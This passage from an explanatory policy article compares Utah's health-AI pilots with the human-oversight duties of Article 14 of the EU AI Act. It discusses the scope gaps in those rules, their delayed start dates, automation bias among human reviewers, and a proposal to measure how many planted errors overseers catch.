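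Utah's approach makes most sense where mistakes are mild and reversible, as with acne creams. It would be much harder to justify for therapy, because a developer would need hundreds of thousands of replies without a disaster to rule out even fairly rare ones. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

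### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The European Union does not ban particular conversations or set a schedule for withdrawing supervision.

The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, which serves much the same purpose as Utah's two physicians.

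Two groups of systems count as high-risk. The first is listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and migration, with some exceptions. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, including many medical devices and possibly software meant to treat depression. Ordinary chatbots and companions mostly fall into neither group, so Article 14 has the same gap as the Illinois act. Both depend on what a company intends its product to do, but users can ask a general chatbot for therapy anyway.

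Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The article's strength is that it puts duties on the system's developer, which, unlike a tired reviewer, can redesign a screen that shows the AI's answer first. The act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

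Article 14's weakness is that being aware of automation bias does not prevent it. Planted errors misled even the trained doctors in the trial Sánchez describes. Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies here, since a company could point to a trained reviewer and a stop button without knowing how many errors the reviewer misses. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Regulators could require companies to plant errors and measure the share that overseers catch.
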